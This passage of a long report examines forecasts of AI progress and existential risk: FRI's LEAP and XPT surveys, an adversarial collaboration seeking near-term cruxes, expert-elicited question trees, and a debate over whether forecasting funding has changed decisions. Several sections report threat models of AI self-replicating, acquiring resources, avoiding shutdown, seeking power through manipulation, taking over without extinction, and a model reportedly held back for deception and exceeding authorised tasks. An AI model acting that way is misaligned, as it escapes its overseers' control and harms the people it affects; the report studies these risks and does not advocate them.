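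Yet LEAP's experts may still get good scores for 2027. The question resolves "yes" only when the Clay Institute recognises a solution, and its rules require at least two years to pass after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, says in FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he gave 2027 just a 2% chance after reading those rules. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2027 question is now certain to resolve "no", because a solution would have had to be published by the end of 2025. The 2030 question depends on how fast mathematicians and the Institute work. The only prize awarded so far came more than seven years after the solution, and a similar delay would push this prize past 2030.

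A panelist who thought in 2025 that AI was incapable of serious mathematics, and answered 0% for 2027, will get a perfect score for that date. The error will show up only in the scores for later dates. If the 2040 question resolves "yes", as now seems almost certain, the quarter of experts who gave it 30% or less will have Brier scores of at least 0.49, and the quarter who gave it 81% or more will have scores below 0.04.

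The panelists' reasons for their forecasts were more informative than their scores will be for some time. Those with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Those with low forecasts tended to dismiss such announcements or not mention them, and many thought the problems needed a kind of creativity that current AI lacked. The panelists with high forecasts were right about what AI could do, although another company achieved it first.

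In another LEAP forecast, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on FRI's forecasting benchmark by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), which criticises how FRI summarised the survey. FRI has since announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that some AI systems are probably already level with superforecasters.

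Someone using LEAP's forecasts of AI capabilities should probably move the dates earlier, especially in mathematics and software. The same correction doesn't necessarily apply to forecasts of how much people will use AI or what governments will do about it. In the 2025 survey, forecasters underestimated revenue but greatly overestimated public concern.

### From speed to danger

In LEAP's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, FRI asked about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. Respondents answered first assuming that AI progress up to 2030 matches the slow scenario, then assuming that it matches the rapid one. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers.

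| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

We can use these figures to estimate roughly how much a mistake about the speed of AI progress would change someone's risk estimate. If they gave rapid progress a 25% chance, ignoring the moderate scenario, they would put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%. If the recent surprises led them to raise that 25% to 75%, their estimate would double to 8%. That is a large change in a probability of mass death. But the experts' estimate in the XPT for the same kind of catastrophe was almost six times the superforecasters', and a doubling would close well under half of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

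LEAP's experts also gave a lower estimate, even assuming rapid progress (10%), than the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022 without that assumption (12%). In the nearly four years between the two estimates, ChatGPT was released and AI progressed faster than most people expected, so the difference probably has more to do with who FRI recruited than with changes in AI.

LEAP's superforecasters were more worried than its experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public. Both groups thought that if such an event happened, there was a one in four chance it would come by 2031, so some evidence may arrive fairly soon. Forecasters disagreed about what would follow, and some wrote that they expected a smaller disaster to lead governments to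 impose safeguards before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. A panelist who believes this could expect rapid AI progress, predict every benchmark correctly and still give a low estimate of catastrophe. Their accuracy about AI progress wouldn't show whether they were right about how governments would respond.

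## Can forecasters find near-term questions that would settle the disagreement about AI risk?

FRI chose the XPT's short-range questions itself, and the answers so far have provided little evidence about whose estimates of existential risk to trust. In its next projects, FRI asked people who disagreed about the risk, and people who knew the subject well, to suggest better questions. It wanted cruxes, which are questions whose answers would substantially change someone's estimate of existential risk by 2100, and it wanted as many as possible to resolve by 2030.

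### How to measure a crux

Suppose someone puts the risk at 10%. They give some event a 30% chance of happening by 2030, and they would raise their estimate to 20% if it did. They must then lower it to about 5.7% if it doesn't, so that the later estimates still average out to today's 10%:

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5.7% = 10%

The expected shift is the average size of the change, which here is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4.3, or 6 percentage points. A more alarming event can be a worse crux. If it would raise the estimate to 50% but has only a 2% chance of happening, the expected shift is 1.6 points, because in the other 98% of cases the estimate falls only to 9.2%. FRI calls such events "red flags", which are worth watching for but probably won't settle an argument.

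The averaging rule also limits how much sceptics can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a sceptic whose forecast conflicted with this rule. The sceptic saw a 50% chance that the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They then realised that the forecast was probably too low already, and multiplied it by ten.

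Percentage points make a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% look trivial, although the risk has doubled. FRI therefore uses a logarithmic measure, the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that Ought used in its contest. If the estimate is p now and r after the answer, the information gained is

r log(r / p) + (1 − r) log((1 − r) / (1 − p))

FRI averages this over "yes" and "no", weighted by the forecaster's own probability of each, and calls the result the question's value of information. It then divides that value by the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. On this scale, the question with a 30% chance of "yes" scores 6.7% of the maximum and the one with a 2% chance scores 3.3%.

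### Eight weeks of organised argument

In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them. FRI defined "existential catastrophe" as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

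Critics of the XPT had complained that its participants barely engaged with each other. This time the sceptics began by reading a series of essays on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

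The sceptics' median estimate of the risk by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them mentioned how politicians and the public had responded to AI, or the possibility of regulation. GPT-4 had just come out, and one participant lowered their estimate from 60% to 30% partly because a pause in AI research seemed more likely.

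Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result either. When FRI asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, the two groups gave similar lists. But a commenter on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, FRI's online summary, noticed that the sceptics had left out the first point on the concerned group's list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. People can also repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

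It may be fairly normal for beliefs to change so little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% gave more complicated answers. The journal version of FRI's study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), describes itself as exploring the limits of the method.

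### What would change their minds by 2030?

The participants and FRI came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the best into 33 questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and asked for about an hour's work on four more. The table shows some of the most informative questions. The figures are medians for each group, so they don't always satisfy the averaging rule.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of "yes" | Concerned: risk if "yes" | Sceptics: chance of "yes" | Sceptics: risk if "yes" |
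|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group concludes that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their estimate of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The XPT's median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
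| Top superforecasters see a 90% chance that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the median concerned participant, the question about alignment researchers was worth 2.4% of the maximum. For the median sceptic, the question about superforecasters was worth 1.15%, and the one about alignment researchers was worth nothing. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants took a change of mind among people whose reasoning they trust as a sign that something important had probably happened, and weren't simply deferring to their peers. That is sensible, but it leaves open what that development would be.

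The median participant in both groups expected to learn nothing from several popular candidates for a crux: whether the US economy grows by 4% a year, whether AI writes successful apps and academic articles, and whether the government requires testing before release. Participants' own best questions were worth more, with a median of 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

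A different calculation shows which questions would bring the two sides together. FRI paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, and in 49 of the 121 pairs the question about METR's findings would reduce disagreement most. In one typical pair, a sceptic whom FRI calls Blake put the risk at 0.2% and a concerned participant called Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If the answer is "yes", Yael goes up to 30.5% and Blake hardly moves, so the gap widens to about 30 points. If it is "no", Yael goes down to 19.4% and the gap narrows to about 19. Blake gave "yes" a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which FRI combined into 22%. The expected gap is then

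0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

which is about one point less than before. FRI's logarithmic measure puts the reduction at 5.35%.

The expected gap shrinks only because Blake and Yael disagree about how likely a "yes" is. If both had given it the same chance, Yael's two possible estimates would average 22.9% and Blake's 0.2%, so the expected gap would still be 22.7 points. A good crux of this kind therefore has to be a question that matters to the two sides and that they predict differently.

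A "yes" would look more important if the gap between the groups were measured as a ratio. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% while the median concerned participant's stayed at 25%, so the ratio would fall from 250 to 25. But the sceptics thought a "yes" was very unlikely. If the concerned group was right about the chance of a "yes", the question is worth about 120 times as much to the sceptics as they expected.

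Participants also disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. Some of the concerned group would find it reassuring that evaluators had caught the problem in time. One sceptic pointed out that a model might only just meet the criteria, and that people would probably respond with stronger safeguards. The wording is broad enough to include such marginal cases. An AI system might "evade being deactivated" by paying several cloud companies to run spare copies, or by breaking into guarded data centres, which would be much harder.

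Some questions would probably widen the disagreement. A concerned participant called Riley put the risk at 30%, and would lower it to 15% if the alignment researchers became less worried or raise it to about 34% if they didn't. A sceptic called Claire would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Both expected the researchers not to become less worried, so the expected gap between them grows from 30 points to about 33.

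These numbers depend on people knowing how they would react, and there are signs that they don't. In a ten-minute forecast, the concerned group's median answer was that two AI disasters of increasing size would raise the risk to 37%. After about an hour's thought, the group's median for nearly the same question was 17%. The concerned group also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but some of them later lowered their estimates because of policy news. Much of the ranking is also noise, especially for the sceptics, because each group had only 11 people.

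FRI may have missed better questions. It also didn't ask about combinations of surprises, which could change people's minds more than any single surprise. But Rosenberg and colleagues argue that if a single decisive crux existed, people who thought about it carefully would probably disagree less already.

### Disagreements that will outlast 2030

The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave an 88% chance. But when FRI asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045.

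The sceptics thought some important tasks would still need people, and that machines would be able to do physical work much later than mental work. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, perhaps because it was too expensive or people had decided against it. The concerned group put the chance at 4%.

They also disagreed about what AI systems would try to do. Many concerned participants thought that a system with almost any ambitious goal would have reason to take resources from people and remove threats to its plans. The sceptics accepted that this could happen but saw no strong reason to expect it. Blake pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their homes but don't try to hunt down every cockroach on Earth.

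The groups disagreed less when FRI asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in typical human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| Group | Before 2100 | 2100 to 2200 | 2200 to 3023 | None in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 35% | 3% | 1% | 60% |
| Sceptics | 7.6% | 12% | 20% | 70% |

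This agreement is weaker than it appears. Most of the sceptics' 7.6% came from low well-being, and extinction accounted for less than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody has a track record of forecasting centuries ahead. The timing also matters for decisions made now, because a danger that arrives after 2200 leaves generations to prepare.

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that a more general difference lies behind all this. Sceptics start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrust long theoretical arguments. The concerned group starts from the fact that many large animals died out when humans arrived. Commenters on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* weren't sure that this was a difference in worldview. One asked whether the concerned group also trusted long arguments on other subjects, since otherwise they might be making an exception for a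 belief they were attached to. Another suggested that the group had to rely on long arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why, while a sceptic can point to the past.

A third commenter replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when necessary, and that failing to persuade a group of proven forecasters is strong evidence against the argument for AI risk. That failure would be stronger evidence if FRI had picked its sceptics at random. It chose people who still put the risk below 1% after hearing about it for four months in the XPT, so it selected them partly for not being persuaded.

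### Losing control without dying out

AI could also take over the world and leave most people alive. In March 2024, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its results, objecting that the focus on extinction omitted this possibility and might be misleading. Greenblatt broadly shared the concerned group's estimates, but thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome.

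Someone with that view who saw a 25% chance of an extremely bad outcome might put extinction at 5%. They would look fairly moderate on FRI's main question and fall short of the 10% that FRI was looking for when it recruited the concerned group. Similarly, one participant came to think during the project that AI might take over without causing extinction. They gave this a 10% chance and lowered their estimate of existential catastrophe from 65% to 55%, though they were no less worried about a takeover.

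FRI's broader questions don't fill this gap. If people lived comfortably under AI rule but had no say in their future, none of the listed bad outcomes would have happened. The question about AI becoming the main force in the world covers a takeover, but, as Greenblatt pointed out, it may also cover people choosing to follow AI advisers that serve them well. FRI has acknowledged that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

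A better definition might change the size of the disagreement but probably wouldn't remove it. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group gave a median of 32% and the sceptics gave 1%. So the groups disagree about much more than whether a few people would survive. The median sceptic didn't expect AI to be in charge until 2450, so few sceptics can have thought a takeover likely this century.

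### Asking experts for better questions

Between May 2022 and October 2023, FRI tried another way of finding cruxes. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person first estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, defined as in the XPT. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that estimate, sometimes assuming that an earlier event had already happened. The result was a tree of possible futures with a probability on each branch.

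FRI turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and what they would consider the extinction risk to be if it did or did not happen. FRI then compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two existing platforms. The table gives the top five from each set, with their average value as a share of the maximum.

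| From the interviews | Value | From the platforms | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective (by 2050) | 6.34% | OpenAI's Superalignment project succeeds | 0.28% |
| AI systems take away many people's basic rights or property (by 2030) | 3.55% | A machine passes a Turing test that settles a well-known bet | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning (by 2030) | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
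| Developers try to shut down an AI that seeks power (by 2050) | 1.59% | Machines match human intelligence | 0.14% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible (by 2030) | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than every platform question. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, a difference that would arise by chance only about 2.5% of the time. Among questions that resolve later, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference could more easily have arisen by chance.

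McCaslin and colleagues wrote precise criteria for events that sound vague. The question about rights and property, for example, resolves "yes" if AI systems in any country stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. An asset freeze that affects at least 1% of the population for more than a year would also count.

The comparison shows that popularity is a poor guide to which questions matter for existential risk, though it is a little unfair to the platforms, whose users chose questions that interested them and weren't trying to predict extinction. Only 7% of the platform questions that FRI classified by topic dealt with harm caused by AI, compared with 20% of the interview questions. Encouragingly, questions suggested mostly by worried experts were informative to fairly sceptical superforecasters.

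The figures are uncertain. With only eight forecasters, one person who found a question extremely informative could account for most of its average. They made some of the forecasts very quickly, and like the participants in the adversarial collaboration, they may not react as they predicted. The method was also expensive. McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that produce only one or two questions each, using language models for some of the work.

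### Would faster AI research be dangerous?

In 2025, METR and FRI ran a pilot study on a more specific worry, that AI will speed up its own development. Ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting estimated how likely a threefold acceleration was and how it would affect the world.

The study measured progress by "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in methods. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an older one, and better methods have halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The acceleration would count if effective compute grew by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

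The experts gave this a median chance of 20% and the superforecasters gave it 8%. When both groups assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. Assuming high scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, made little difference, since many participants already expected them by 2027.

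That looks like a very good crux, but only for the speed of progress. The study also asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving in a single year. For each event, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap, because both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions. For example, if 0.4% and 20% both double, they become 0.8% and 40%, and the second is still 50 times the first.

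Most of the experts took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform the world. The superforecasters were divided about whether it implied AGI, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst effects. METR warns that participants may have understood the definitions differently. The groups were small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so one or two different recruits could have changed the medians considerably.

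### Which cruxes have resolved?

The clearest case by late 2026 is a mathematics question from the adversarial collaboration, which asked whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, a Millennium Prize Problem or one of the remaining problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list. The concerned group gave this a 10% chance and the sceptics gave it 20%. AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. FRI's criteria require only that a panel agrees AI supplied the key pieces, so the question can be resolved without waiting for the Clay Institute.

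Yet this result was hardly a crux for anyone. The median concerned participant had said the risk would be 20% after a "yes" and about 24% after a "no", while the sceptics' figures were 0.12% and 0.10%. The sceptics came closer to predicting an extraordinary advance in AI, but by their own account it should barely affect how dangerous they think AI is.

Another question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it had sought power, for example by manipulating people or resisting control. This may have come close to a "yes". *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) describes how OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which reportedly showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. This probably doesn't count, because holding back a release is not the same as disabling a model. A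 "yes" would have doubled the median sceptic's estimate to 0.2%.

The question about AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown stays open until the end of 2030. In October 2026, METR's best guess was that catastrophic risk from misalignment in Anthropic's models had been low that July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. That suggests METR did not yet think the models could survive on their own despite efforts to stop them.

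The pilot's acceleration question is also still open, but its forecasts from 2025 may prove too low. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research. The estimate can't settle the question because it doesn't measure effective compute.

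It is harder to tell whether the participants have changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues published individual forecasts anonymously, and those forecasts date from the project or soon afterwards, before most of these advances. Superforecasters on FRI's LEAP panel have raised their estimates of how important AI will be by 2040, but that is little evidence about their views on extinction. The crux about superforecasters themselves would give a more direct answer, since it requires FRI to survey the XPT's superforecasters again in 2030.

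## Have these forecasts changed any decisions?

In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Marcus Abramovitch argued that effective altruist funders had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without tangible results. He argued this even though he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful, since he was the top-ranked trader on Manifold for about a year and has won tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket.

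For comparison, he listed what the movement had achieved elsewhere: hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, about 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity, and AI laws that had passed or nearly passed. He couldn't point to much forecasting work that had demonstrably improved decisions. He accepted that funders should sometimes support projects that are unlikely to succeed, but said they have to stop when those projects fail. He suspected the funding continued because forecasting is fun and had become part of the movement's culture.

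His standard is hard to meet because someone has to know what the decision would have been without the forecast, and then show that the new decision was better. Officials can read a forecast with interest, and reports can cite it, without changing any decisions.

### How much money has forecasting received?

Abramovitch said he had added up figures from the spreadsheets of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). But in late 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* page listed 31 grants totalling just over $44 million. That total probably leaves out some grants it counted as work on AI risk, such as the $1.07 million it gave FRI for a panel of AI experts. One of Abramovitch's critics put the total at about $50 million over nearly a decade, or roughly $5 million a year. Other funders' grants and investments in companies like Manifold would raise the total, but Abramovitch didn't publish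 a breakdown that reaches $100 million.

Abramovitch was more accurate in saying that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had received tens of millions. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $10.08 million over three years for FRI, on top of an earlier $6.3 million. Three smaller grants for AI projects bring the total to about $17.9 million. He also wrongly listed the Swift Centre as receiving millions, and accepted the correction when the centre replied that most of its income came from clients.

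The annual funding figures are disputed too. Abramovitch wrote of tens of millions of dollars a year. One commenter reported that Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund had granted $15.9 million in 2025. Another guessed that forecasting received about $10 million a year of the money for AI and other long-term risks, and thought that reaching even that figure required counting projects like AI 2027 and METR.

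A smaller total doesn't answer the main complaint, since $44 million with no benefit would also be a waste. But much of the funding may be recent. If the $44 million includes all the 2025 grants, more than a third of it was awarded that year, and FRI's largest grant runs until 2028. A superforecaster at Founders Pledge, which has also funded forecasting, shared much of Abramovitch's scepticism but thought it was too early to know whether the work had been useful. Abramovitch asked when, if ever, it would be reasonable to give up.

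People also disagreed about what to compare forecasting with. One commenter pointed out that Abramovitch's list of successes included no advances in technical AI safety, so the same standard might count against alignment research too. Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, suggested comparing FRI with organisations such as Our World in Data, Epoch AI and policy think tanks, whose benefits are spread widely and hard to measure. Abramovitch replied that FRI could still estimate how much money depended on a decision and how much more likely its work had made the better choice.

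### A funding call for better benchmarks

Rosenberg co-founded and runs FRI, a stake he disclosed at the start of his reply. He offered one example that outsiders can partly check, a call for proposals from Open Philanthropy that he said the XPT had helped to inspire. The XPT's participants expected AI to do very well on most existing benchmarks within a few years, he said, and those scores had little to do with their disagreements about AI's impact. People at the funder had told FRI that these findings played a role.

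Open Philanthropy launched the call in late 2023 and closed it in July 2024, after funding $25 million in grants. It wanted tests for AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as web browsers to carry out long tasks. The hardest tasks were meant to take a human professional at least a few hours and to clearly matter in the real world. Ideally, a high score would worry a sceptic, and a low score would reassure someone who expected a catastrophe soon.

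The call cites the XPT as an example of how debate tends not to produce agreement. In a footnote, Open Philanthropy compares the most worried third of participants, whose median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 7.5%, with the least worried third, whose median was 0.01%. Both groups expected the best model to score about 87% on MATH and 89% on MMLU by 2030. Because their forecasts for these benchmarks were so similar, the results can't do much to settle their 750-fold disagreement about the risk of extinction.

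Another footnote cites FRI's adversarial collaboration as preliminary evidence that harder, more realistic tests might do better. The footnote refers to the question about AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown, which mattered to the sceptics and drew very different forecasts from the two sides.

This largely supports Rosenberg's account. The call does not say that the XPT prompted it, and most of its case rests on the weaknesses of existing benchmarks and on public disagreements among AI researchers. But Ezra Karger commented on a draft and took part in discussions that shaped a related call, so FRI's findings clearly reached the people who wrote this one. The pattern of disagreement was useful to them even though the forecasts of the scores turned out to be too low.

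We can try Abramovitch's method on this case. Suppose there was a 90% chance that Open Philanthropy would have issued the same call anyway, and that the money did 20% more good there than it would have done elsewhere. The XPT's contribution would then be worth

0.1 × $25 million × 0.2 = $0.5 million

If the chance was only 50% and the money did twice as much good, the contribution would be worth $12.5 million. The case shows that the XPT influenced a funder, but nobody has published an estimate of either number, so the value of that influence is unknown.

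Some people think the call may have done harm. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that at least two grants went to professors developing agents, including about $1 million to Princeton for a test of software engineering. Better tests can help developers improve their systems. Open Philanthropy had considered the risk that the benchmarks would speed up dangerous AI, and judged that the benefits were greater.

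Open Philanthropy also funded FRI, so it was an unusually receptive audience. It gave FRI $100,000 through the benchmark call to work on a test of how well language models forecast. In the related call, a *Request for Proposals* for research on the real-world impacts of language models, Open Philanthropy cited the XPT as an example of the kind of project it wanted. That call closed in May 2024 after funding $2 million in grants, including one for a panel of experts to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects. If this was the panel for which FRI received $1.07 million, FRI got more than half of the money.

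### AI companies and governments

According to Rosenberg, much of FRI's influence on particular decisions is confidential. He says FRI has informed decisions, mostly through its work on biological and cyber risks, about the leading AI companies' policies on which safeguards they need as their models become more capable. He also says FRI has advised senior US national security officials and informed research at American and British government agencies. It has presented to the Congressional Budget Office and the UK's science and technology department, among others.

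A presentation is weak evidence that anyone's decision changed. Working directly with a company is stronger evidence, but outsiders can't see what the company would otherwise have done. FRI shows its case studies to its funders and asks them to judge their value, which is a real check, although these funders had already chosen to support FRI. Abramovitch offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement and said he might change his mind if he saw the details. Rosenberg hopes to publish more case studies and has promised a fuller account of FRI's impact.

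The public evidence of the forecasts' influence is mostly citations. The International AI Safety Report, the AI Index, several major newspapers and reports by RAND, a policy research organisation, have cited FRI's work. FRI sets itself targets for prominent citations. Citations show that people who write for policymakers consider the forecasts worth mentioning, but policymakers may never read the passages that cite them.

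Forecasts could also make a decision worse. One reader of Rosenberg's reply thought the companies' policies were either poor or ignored for the sake of profit, and that the companies would have behaved the same without FRI. The reader added that FRI's advice might have weakened the policies, because superforecasters put the risk of extinction so low. Rosenberg answered that FRI's work with companies mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. Most participants in FRI's biosecurity study expected AI to match expert virologists years later than it did.

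Rosenberg conceded that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream" he had long had for it. He said FRI still struggles to identify people who forecast AI accurately, and to fit forecasts about policies to what decision-makers need. He was surprised by how few experts in industry and policy expected the transformative change that AI company leaders and safety researchers often describe. As a result, FRI's studies have included too few people who expect transformative change for it to compare their forecasts properly with those of people who expect gradual change. He remains uncertain whether the research will have enough impact in future.

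Other forecasters also say they have influenced companies and governments. The Swift Centre says it has helped leading AI companies with decisions and was advising a British minister's team on a central piece of policy. It couldn't give details of its work with the companies either.

### Why organisations ignore accurate forecasts

The founder of Cultivate Labs has run prediction markets inside organisations since 2006, and counts more than 150 companies, government agencies and think tanks as past or present clients. The founder says clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers didn't use the results, never because the forecasts weren't accurate enough. The two problems reinforce each other, since employees have little reason to forecast if managers ignore the results.

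The founder had watched organisations ignore strikingly accurate forecasts about product demand, late launches and budget overruns. Acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control. Managers welcomed forecasts that supported what they already wanted to do. This is one supplier's account of why its customers left, and suppliers may prefer not to blame their own product. But the founder was also admitting that the product often failed to change decisions, which does not help to sell it.

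The Swift Centre's executive director, a former policy adviser at the UK Treasury, describes more ordinary obstacles. Some ministers couldn't read a graph properly. If an official put a bare percentage in a memo, the minister's office would probably send it back as too technical. Senior officials often didn't know which risks to worry about, so a precise answer to a question someone else had chosen was little help. Both the British government and US intelligence have closed internal forecasting markets.

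The director thinks forecasts are most useful when two people in the same meeting discover that their probabilities are 40 points apart, a disagreement that words such as "likely" would have hidden. The superforecaster at Founders Pledge heard something similar while investigating a grant to set up a forecasting team at a security think tank. Almost everyone they interviewed valued the process of writing useful questions, breaking down arguments and bringing disagreements into the open, and saw good forecasts as a by-product. The superforecaster also knew of no important institution that would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one.

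These accounts suggest that funders have paid too much attention to accuracy. The founder of Cultivate Labs wants them to study ways for leaders to agree in advance how a forecast will affect a decision. For instance, an AI company could promise to start a security upgrade once the aggregate forecast gives a 5% chance of reaching the next risk tier within a year. This promise would make the forecast harder to ignore. It would also produce the sort of evidence Abramovitch asked for, because anyone who saw the promise and the forecast could check whether the company acted.

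AI companies may be easier to persuade with forecasts than the average ministry. Rosenberg finds people in AI unusually interested in forecasts, perhaps because they are comfortable with numbers and face so much uncertainty. But an AI company that acts on a worrying forecast may have to delay a valuable product, which gives its managers a strong reason to ignore the forecast.

A randomised trial would be much better evidence of whether forecasts change decisions than people's recollections. An economist who works with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, is planning one in social science. An AI safety funder could run a similar trial by showing crowd forecasts to half of its grantmakers, chosen at random, and checking whether they choose different projects from the other half. It would have to wait for the projects' results to find out whether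 those choices were better.

### Alignment research and careers

Rosenberg's examples are about companies, governments, funders and public debate. None involves an alignment researcher who changed agendas because of a forecast. Even Open Philanthropy's call for benchmark proposals was about what AI systems can do, and it excluded proposals to measure their alignment or values.

The clearest example on a technical question is a small one. Geodesic used prediction markets to choose three student projects in alignment research, though the rejected projects provide no comparison for judging that choice.

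There is also some anecdotal evidence. A commenter on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, who had spent a lot of time in three shared offices, said that Manifold and other prediction markets had made people in two of them more interested in forecasting, with tangible effects on people's research and choice of projects. The commenter linked to one example but said that most of the changes were harder to document. Another commenter had heard that forecasts of when AGI would arrive had affected priorities in AI safety, but gave no specific case.

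Forecasts have probably had more effect on careers, though it isn't clear that crowd forecasts were responsible. Rosenberg points out that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours bases some of its advice on when advanced AI might arrive, that AI 2027 inspired popular videos, and that a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" informs much of the company's work. But neither AI 2027, which a small team wrote, nor Amodei's own prediction is a crowd forecast. Rosenberg also mentions the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, which does combine many people's estimates. Abramovitch doubted that people had learned much about AI timelines from forecasting research.

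Forecasting platforms may have helped some people get into AI safety. One of Abramovitch's readers noted that Joel Becker, another former top trader on Manifold, went on to METR, and that Lifland later helped write AI 2027. A good forecasting record can show employers that an unknown person has sound judgement. But the curiosity about the future that drew these people to forecasting might have led them to AI safety anyway, and we can't tell from a few successes how many others spent years on Manifold and gained nothing from it. Abramovitch guessed that people had spent thousands of person-years on forecasting in total.

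### Who should pay for platforms?

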